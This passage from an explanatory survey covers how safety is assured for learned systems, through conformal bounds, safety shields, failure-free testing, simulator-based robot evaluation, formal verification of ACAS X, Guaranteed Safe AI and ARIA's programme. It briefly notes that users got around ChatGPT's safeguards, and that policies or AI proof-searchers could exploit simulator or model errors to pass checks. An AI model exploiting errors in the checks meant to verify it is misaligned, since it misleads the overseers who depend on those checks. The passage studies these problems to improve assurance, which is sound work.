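Prinster and colleagues avoid smoothness assumptions about the outside world by using the agent's own action probabilities. An agent may not know how the world will respond to an action, but it can calculate how likely each of its policies is to choose that action. If a safe policy takes an action 1% of the time and a new policy takes it 10% of the time, each failure that followed this action in the old data counts ten times in the estimate of the new policy's risk.

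The method caps this ratio. The agent keeps to the safe policy when the cap is near zero and follows the new one when the cap is very high. The method starts from the lowest cap and raises it step by step, stopping before the estimated risk, which includes an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds the user's limit. This order matters because an agent that picked the least cautious policy that looked safe would be subject to the optimizer's curse.

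In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecule design task, where many sequences are infeasible. Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With it, the share followed the limit the user set. Loose limits, above 60%, led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The method requires a starting policy with acceptable risk and a fixed distribution of situations that the agent meets. The second requirement fits a system that answers separate questions better than one that drives, because a new driving policy also changes the situations the car meets. The agent's knowledge of its own choices also doesn't help with changes it didn't cause, such as roads freezing.

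### Learning the bound from each mistake

*Adaptive conformal prediction* does not assume a limit on the distribution shift. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes how it re-estimates the bound while the system runs. In a simple version with a target failure rate of 5%, the bound rises by 95 cm whenever the error exceeds it and falls by 5 cm whenever it doesn't. The rises and falls balance only if 5% of the errors exceed the bound, so over a long period the failure rate approaches 5%, however the distribution changes.

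This guarantee applies over the long run. If the car moves from dry roads, where its bound is zero, to the slippery surface, the bound has to rise by 42.5 m. At 95 cm per failure, that takes 45 failures, any of which could be a crash. Larger steps would reduce the number of failures but make the bound fluctuate in normal driving. The method also requires the true outcome to be observed after each prediction. It therefore suits frequent, harmless errors, such as small mistakes in the predicted position a fraction of a second ahead.

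*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in simulations where friction, mass, gravity and other properties change between episodes and the robot cannot observe them. A learned model infers the current dynamics from the robot's recent movements. When the robot is close to a hazard, a *shield* predicts the results of several candidate actions and rejects any that are not safe by a margin based on the adaptive bound. If none is safe enough, it picks the one with the best margin.

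Kwon and colleagues tested two robots on four tasks, with hidden properties well outside the range used in training. They compared their method with six others, all of which received the true values of the hidden properties. Their full method, which also penalises risky actions during training, consistently had one of the best combinations of high reward and few violations. Two of the other methods also had few violations but earned less reward, and the other four varied widely. Each method had only three training runs.

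Kwon and colleagues prove that, if a safe action is always available, the long-run share of unsafe steps will not exceed the permitted failure rate, which they set at 2%. The proof also assumes that the error bound holds with 98% probability at each step, but adaptive conformal prediction achieves this rate only on average over time. They warn that trusting such guarantees when their assumptions don't hold can create false confidence. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection and testing it under harder shifts and rare events.

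## What can testing and simulation establish before deployment?

Kwon and colleagues advise testing a safety shield under rare events, but this is hard to do because an ordinary test contains few of them unless it is very large. Simulation can produce as many rare events as a developer wants, but a simulator is also a model and can represent them inaccurately.

### How much a failure-free test proves

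Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this to 5% and solve for p, we get approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any larger p, a clean run of n trials would have less than a 5% chance, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 trips without a crash, the crash rate could still be 3%. It takes about 300 clean trips to rule out a rate above 1%, which is the share of slippery trips in the braking example.

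In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The Waymo crash study covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of that distance.

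A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a fleet whose true death rate is half the human rate would probably fail the original test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

### Why past miles lose their value

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they reflect the conditions the system will meet in use, and that the system stays the same. None of these assumptions holds for a fleet of cars. For example, Waymo's failures at closed freeway lanes occurred in groups rather than independently.

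Like a conformal bound, a limit calculated in a city with few slippery roads may not hold in a city with many.

Software updates change the system being tested. Suppose 3,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day and receive new software every two months. Each version covers 18 million miles, so even if nobody dies, the upper bound on the death rate is one per 6 million miles, about 15 times the human rate. Most of the code stays the same from one version to the next, so discarding all the earlier evidence would be wasteful. But it is hard to judge how much of that evidence still applies when a change to one feature can cause a failure in another, as it did with Waymo and the school buses.

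### Why developers use simulators

Robot developers usually have far less evidence than this. Most studies test a policy in only 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Even after 40 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 7%. Real trials are also slow. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, cite an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work.

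Testing in a simulator is cheap, hurts nobody, and lets the developer choose the conditions. If 1% of trips are on slippery roads, a car has to make about 30,000 real trips to get 300 on slippery roads. In a simulator, the developer can run those 300 directly. If the car never crashes in them, its crash rate on slippery roads is probably at most about 1%, which adds at most about 0.01 percentage points to its overall crash rate.

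That calculation requires the developer to have considered slippery roads, know how common they are, and have a simulator that gets the friction right. If the simulator uses the dry-road braking model, every simulated car on ice stops in 25.5 m and passes the test. The difference between how things look and move in a simulator and in reality is called the *sim-to-real gap*. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that models learned from real data could narrow this gap, and proposes that agents do most of their training and testing in such models, with occasional checks in the real world.

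### How well simulated success predicts real success

In *WorldGym*, an early system of this kind, a robot's policy chooses an action, a video model generates what the robot's camera would see next, and the policy responds to the generated images. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then judges whether the robot completed its task. Success rates in WorldGym correlated highly with those on real robots, and WorldGym preserved the order of the policies across versions and sizes.

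Later papers report even closer agreement, though it appears to depend heavily on the choice of world model. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compares eight policies over 4,188 simulated trials and finds a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models.

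Realistic images are a poor guide to whether a simulator is a useful test. Chen and Zhu (2026) warn in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* that a convincing video can break physical laws, for example by showing a glass that shatters before it hits the ground. Ma and colleagues studied 324,000 simulated rollout segments and found that a world model's value as a test depends mainly on whether it keeps following the robot's actions over a long rollout, rather than on how realistic it looks in the short term.

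Hand-built simulators do not always rank policies correctly either. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compares five policies' results in a widely used simulator with their published results on real robots. The rank correlation was 0.60, so if there were no ties, the simulator ranked two of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

### Why a correct ranking is not a failure rate

Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 95% and 99% of real trials, and a simulator gives 95%, 97.5% and 99.5%. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates is exactly 1, but every simulated failure rate is half the real one. A developer could use these results to choose which policy to keep working on, but they would mislead someone deciding whether the best policy is safe enough to release.

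Real simulators make much larger errors than this, in both directions. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation than on the real robot, by 9 to 31 percentage points. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. The paper recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones, but that limit does not hold for all simulators. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a policy that stacked dishes in 100% of real trials did so in only 34% of simulated ones, although the simulator did not rank any of the policies on that task in the wrong order.

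Learned world models often overrate weak policies in particular. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports this for two world models and suggests that it happens because a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations still tends to predict success when a policy strays from them. Adding recordings of failures to ProWorld's training data reduced the problem. By ProWorld's fitted lines, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 26% without the failure data and 19% with it.

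Models can also underrate policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a comparison model that scored the three strongest of eight policies 12 to 18 points too low. PrimeSim itself ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. That is a good result, although the reference was a conventional simulator rather than a real robot. It is still far too imprecise to support a safety claim about failures that should happen once in a million trials.

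The program that judges the outcome adds its own errors. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked an automatic judge on 48 real robot episodes, half of them failures. The judge scored six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other mistakes.

These comparisons also depend on which policies the researchers tested. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator that ranks familiar policies well may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the simulator. Training a policy in the simulator and then testing it there makes such exploitation more likely.

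### Whether simulators show how and where policies fail

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the ways robot policies fail. They ran the same policies in each world model and in a reference environment, then compared the type of failure, the stage of the task when it happened, and the conditions that caused it. In one example, the robot drops a cloth in the reference environment but reaches for the wrong object in the world model. Both attempts count as failures, so comparing success rates would miss the difference, but an engineer who relied on the world model would try to fix the robot's planning instead of its grip.

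On 20 two-armed tasks, the world models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurs were wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which policies fail.

The most worrying result concerns small changes in the scene, such as moving a basket. The researchers picked pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate dropped in the reference environment. The world models understated the drop in 95.2% of cases on these tasks. Because of how the pairs were selected, this figure does not apply to scene changes in general. But these are the changes a safety engineer most needs to know about, since they show the limits within which the system works.

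Simulators are more useful for finding failures than for showing that there are none. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, edited images to create hazardous scenes and ran a policy in them. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still on it. The team then recreated the scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. Researchers can check a simulated failure this way, but a simulated success doesn't show them where the real robot might fail. This simulator also had trouble with contact between objects, sometimes making new ones appear, and its episodes lasted only eight seconds.

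### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Badithela and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. They run a policy in many simulated environments, repeat a random sample of these tests on a real robot, and use the sample to correct the simulator's bias:

estimated real success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) in the paired tests.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of all simulated tests. In the paired tests, it succeeds in 88% of the simulated versions and 78% of the real ones. The correction is −10 points, so the estimated real success rate is 80%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes the interval wide. In experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%. In one case, the gap between simulation and reality was so large that simulation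 did not help.

The saving is modest because developers still need real trials to find the simulator's errors, and the rule of three applies to those errors too. If simulation and reality agree in 1,000 paired tests, up to 0.3% of real trials could still be failures that the simulator misses. To bring that rate below the human death rate per mile, a developer would need the same 275 million real miles as before. Only independent knowledge of the simulator's errors, such as from friction measurements on icy roads, can reduce the number of miles needed.

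### Stating the conditions and arguing the case

Since testing can't cover everything, engineers restrict where a system may operate and write down why they think it is safe there. They call the permitted conditions, such as freeways in daylight and good weather, the operational design domain. Waymo narrowed this domain when it stopped using freeways after its cars entered construction zones.

Restricting a system to certain operating conditions works only if the system can tell when it is about to leave them. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a system may need machine learning to recognise fog or rain, and that such a system, like any runtime monitor, will sometimes be wrong about whether it should be operating.

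ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. It divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, then search for unknown ones until there is good reason to think the remaining risk is low. In the braking example, ice is an unknown hazard until someone tests the car on it. After that, the developer can add a friction sensor or keep the car off icy roads.

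A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is based on this approach. For the braking car, the company might claim that the car always stops in time, argue that it slows to 13 m/s whenever its monitor raises an alarm, and cite brake tests as evidence. It would have to state its assumption that friction never falls much below 0.3. After release, the company can check that assumption, which would otherwise be a guess, against the deceleration of every car that brakes hard, and withdraw the claim if a car slides.

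### The objection that nobody can list the unforeseen

An operational design domain lists the conditions in which a system is allowed to operate, but its designers can list only the properties they foresee will matter. It doesn't exclude conditions that are unusual in other ways. If the domain specifies roads, speeds and daylight but not friction, it includes a sunny, icy road. The school buses were also an ordinary part of the streets where Waymo's cars were allowed to drive.

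Developers can, however, estimate how often they will meet a new kind of hazard without knowing what it will be. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. If 12 kinds of hazard have each turned up once in 10,000 trips, the chance that the next trip brings a kind never seen before is about 12 in 10,000. If the number of hazards seen only once stays high, the developer's list is far from complete. The method requires engineers to notice each new hazard, and the estimate holds only while the mix of trips stays the same. It also does not measure how much harm a new hazard would do.

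The objection is therefore valid against any claim that a list of hazards is complete, but an incomplete list is still useful. Uber already knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, and listing this hazard might have prevented the crash in Tempe. For unforeseen hazards, a wide safety margin is more useful than a longer list, because a slower car is safer whether the road is covered in ice, oil or wet leaves.

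### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies concluded that current machine learning components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. The Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm, instead of using one average error rate. They also recommend that a separate team collect its own test data.

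However much they test, developers cannot confirm before deployment how well a monitor will detect novel inputs. They can hold back some known novelties and see whether the monitor catches them, but the result is a reliable guide only if future novelties resemble the known ones, which nobody can check in advance.

The National Academies' research agenda lists ten gaps, from tools for specifying training data to better metrics. The National Academies found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate machine-learning components once they are part of a larger system or in daily use. Researchers have concentrated on how models perform in expected conditions and, more recently, under slight shifts. They have largely neglected *resilience*, the ability to perform or recover in conditions that nobody predicted. Methods for mathematically verifying neural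 networks could handle only networks orders of magnitude smaller than those used for perception.

### What rules and standards require

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is binding, and it requires a vehicle to recognise the limits of its operational design domain and respond when it is no longer within them. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA has acted mainly after problems emerged, through investigations and recalls.

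In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for aircraft applications that assist pilots or work alongside them. Under the guidance, applicants should define the operational design domain of each learned component, show that the training data represent it, and monitor whether inputs stay inside it. This is close to what the National Academies recommend, but it is not law.

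Medical regulators have paid more attention to changes in the software. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration completed in December 2024, a manufacturer can get advance approval for planned updates to a device, along with the tests that each update must pass. This addresses the problem that each new version makes earlier test evidence out of date. It does less to address changes in the hospital, such as a new type of patient or scanner. In a January 2025 draft, the agency also recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor a device's performance after release.

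## Can a system be proved safe when its model of the world is imperfect?

Unlike a test, a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. With the braking formula, one can prove that a car slowed to 13 m/s stops within 30 m for every friction coefficient of at least 0.3, including values that nobody has tested. But the proof assumes that the formula is accurate and that the friction coefficient is at least 0.3, and only measurements can support those assumptions. On ice the coefficient is lower, so the car needs more than 30 m to stop even though the proof is valid.

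*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, usually with a computer checking the proof. For a system that acts in the physical world, the proof can show only that the system has the property if the world behaves as the model describes.

Engineers can prove a system safe with an imperfect model as long as the model allows everything the real system can do, even if it also allows things the system can't do. Computer scientists call such a model a *sound abstraction*. For a car at 20 m/s, a model that allows any stopping distance from 25.5 to 68 m is imprecise but correct on both the dry and the slippery surface, so a car that always leaves 68 m is safe on both. However, it is hard to know whether a model covers everything the real system can do.

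### Verifying an aircraft collision avoidance system

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It uses a huge table of scores to choose its advice. To prevent collisions without too many alerts, the developers computed these scores by optimising against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) describe how they checked the table as part of the system's development in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

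The table was too large to verify directly, so they first derived a *safe region* for each piece of advice, meaning the positions and speeds from which following the advice avoids a near collision. A near collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. They then produced a computer-checked proof that no near collision can occur if the system gives only advice whose safe region contains the current situation. Finally, they compared the safe regions with the advice in the real table.

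The proof assumes that the system has the exact positions and velocities of both aircraft. It also assumes that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot starts to follow normal advice within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity.

These assumptions determine how early the advice has to come. Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 m/s). A pilot who reacts at once and accelerates at a quarter of gravity needs about 5.5 seconds to gain 30 m, and one who first flies level for five seconds needs about 10.5. The proof also covers pilots who accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity during the five-second delay, but not a pilot who takes ten seconds to react. To be safe for every pilot the proof covers,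 the advice has to come almost 30 seconds before the aircraft are within 152 m of each other horizontally.

The comparison showed that parts of the table were provably safe, but it also found situations where following the table's advice could lead to a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues reported these to the developers. Some may have been false alarms, because the analysis rejected any advice that was not safe to follow forever, even if ACAS X would have corrected it in time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore extended the proofs to advice that the system can correct later, but still found conflicts with the real table.

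An idealised model in which the intruder flies straight was enough to find these problems, since a collision avoidance system should be able to handle that case. But real intruders turn and climb, so the model could not show that the system is safe in general. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) partly removes this limitation by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre, even in ways that make a collision more likely. The proofs need a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy is guaranteed to escape a strictly more manoeuvrable intruder.

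A geometric model leaves out some dangers. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and an older collision avoidance system gave conflicting advice. A proof that assumes pilots follow the system's advice does not apply when a pilot follows the controller instead.

### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to advanced AI. Their framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check. They rank versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

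| Part | Low on the scale | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models audited by experts | Sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| Specification | Natural language interpreted by an AI | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof or a sound limit on the probability of failure |

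Most learned world models used for control would rank near the bottom, as black-box simulators.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for powerful systems, especially when people are trying to make them fail. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. When an AI proposes an action along with a proof, a verifier, which is a much simpler program, can check the proof, so nobody has to understand or trust the AI. Regulators can also challenge the assumptions, because they are written down.

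The framework does not require certainty about the world. A world model can assign probabilities to several theories, or list possibilities without assigning any. The second option is useful for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model can list the things a person might do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in each case. Uncertainty about the model itself weakens the guarantee by an amount that can be calculated. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 100 steps, this minimum is 99% if ε is 0.01%, but only 37% if ε is 1%.

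Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and having a trustworthy backup ready to take over. This adds protection, but it has the same limits as any runtime monitoring.

One objection to safety proofs is that the world may be too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs a model accurate enough for only one plan to work, while a safety proof needs one that covers every way harm could occur. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that theirs makes them explicit, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

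### Biology, people and initial conditions

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal guarantees of safety will not be available soon for the most important threats. For example, engineers verified that the software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the lander would land safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

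Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to predict its effects on the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The effects of a chatbot's answer are also hard to model. The answer might end up in a political speech or a private email, so the chatbot's developer cannot know in advance whose minds the model would have to include.

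Even with a perfect set of laws, a prediction requires *initial conditions*, a description of the situation it starts from. Dickson notes that a map of about one millionth of a human brain took researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest inferring those facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty.

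Both sides cite bridges as evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson replies that structural engineers' models provide estimates, not guarantees. Both are right, but because engineers made bridges much safer with approximate models, the example supports mathematical modelling more than formal proof.

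### Narrower claims and wider models

Some of these objections apply only to very broad claims. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can never produce anything harmful would require a model of human biology, which isn't needed to prove that it cannot produce the pathogens on a given list. Dalrymple and colleagues give the narrower proof as an example of an easier task, along with proving that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. The narrower proof achieves less, since the machine could still produce a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

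In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems from the start to be provably safe. Another participant agreed that this could protect a program against attack, but doubted anyone could prove the program harmless to everything else. For example, a series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server, and no specification can list all such faults. This objection is hard to answer because it applies even to software, where the laws and initial conditions can be known exactly.

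Making a model more conservative, by allowing more behaviour, makes it more likely to include what really happens but reduces what anyone can prove with it. If the model allows a pedestrian at the kerb to step out at any moment, no one can prove that a passing car will never hit anyone unless the car is almost stationary. To prove anything useful, the designer has to exclude some behaviour, and needs evidence that it does not occur.

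### A Bayesian bound on harm

Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a bound for cases where nobody knows which theory of the world is true. The system starts with a set of theories and gives each theory i a prior probability P(i). As data arrive, it updates this to a posterior probability P(i | data). If the true theory i* is in the set, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

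P(harm | i*) ≤ maxᵢ [P(i | data) × P(harm | i)] / (δ × P(i*)).

The maximum is over all the theories, so a single plausible theory that predicts harm is enough to make the bound large.

The proof relies on the fact that the true theory's posterior probability rarely falls far below its prior by chance. The probability that it ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. As long as this doesn't happen, the true theory's term in the maximum is at least δ × P(i*) times the true probability of harm, and dividing by δ × P(i*) gives the bound. The guarantee covers all future decisions together, so it doesn't weaken as the system makes more of them.

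Suppose a car considers two theories, a dry road with a prior of 90% and a slippery road with a prior of 10%. Braking late is safe if the road is dry and causes a crash if it is slippery. The designer sets δ to 5% and P(i*) to 10%, the prior of the slippery road, so that the bound covers the case where the road is slippery. The bound is then 200 times the posterior probability of a slippery road. To keep the bound below 1%, the car may brake late only when that posterior is below 1 in 20,000. If each brake test gives a reading ten times as likely on a dry road as on a slippery one, four tests are enough. On a slippery road, the probability that the posterior ever falls this low is at most 1 in 2,000.

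The bound becomes very loose when there are many theories. With a million equally likely ones, the multiplier is 20 million instead of 200. Calculating the posterior exactly is also usually infeasible, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. The most serious limitation is that the true theory has to be in the set. If every theory leaves out friction, they can all predict that braking late is safe, and the bound offers no protection on ice.

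### The British programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on the largest test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control systems such as power grids with mathematical safety guarantees, but it has moved away from physical systems for now.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the agency cancelled plans to fund specialised AI for this work because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of physical applications and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that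 international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely. Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, now directs the programme, which ends in 2027.

ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and the potential for progress is unusually strong. It did not say that the physical world had proved too hard to model. An earlier American programme had already built verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with a crew. Software suits formal verification well because the program itself is a precise description of much of what the proof has to cover. ARIA still has wider ambitions, and its *Funded projects* describes research on mathematical languages for building sound abstractions of many other kinds of system.

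### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, proofs of this kind took experts so long that they were practical for few projects. In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. AI now writes computer-checked proofs of hard research results. Ammann's 2026 thesis cites AI systems that produce formal proofs at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, and plans for fleets of AI agents to write verified software.

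Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models. Ammann similarly expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so her programme is developing tools to help people write and audit these. She also treats one of Dickson's objections as an open problem: how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system in front of them.

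Making proofs easier to produce could make bad assumptions more dangerous. A proof checker accepts any valid argument, even one that starts from a false premise. An AI using the dry-road model could correctly prove that a car at 20 m/s always stops within 30 m. Dalrymple points out that a proof is harder to game than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case. But it covers only the cases in the model, so an AI that searches for provably safe designs could find one that passes because of an error in the model, much as planners exploit errors in learned models.

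Proofs that take little effort can also improve the models, because engineers can try many sets of assumptions and see which ones the conclusion depends on. For ACAS X, they could repeat the proof assuming slower and slower pilot reactions until it fails. That would give them the longest reaction time the system can tolerate, but they would still have to measure how quickly real pilots react.
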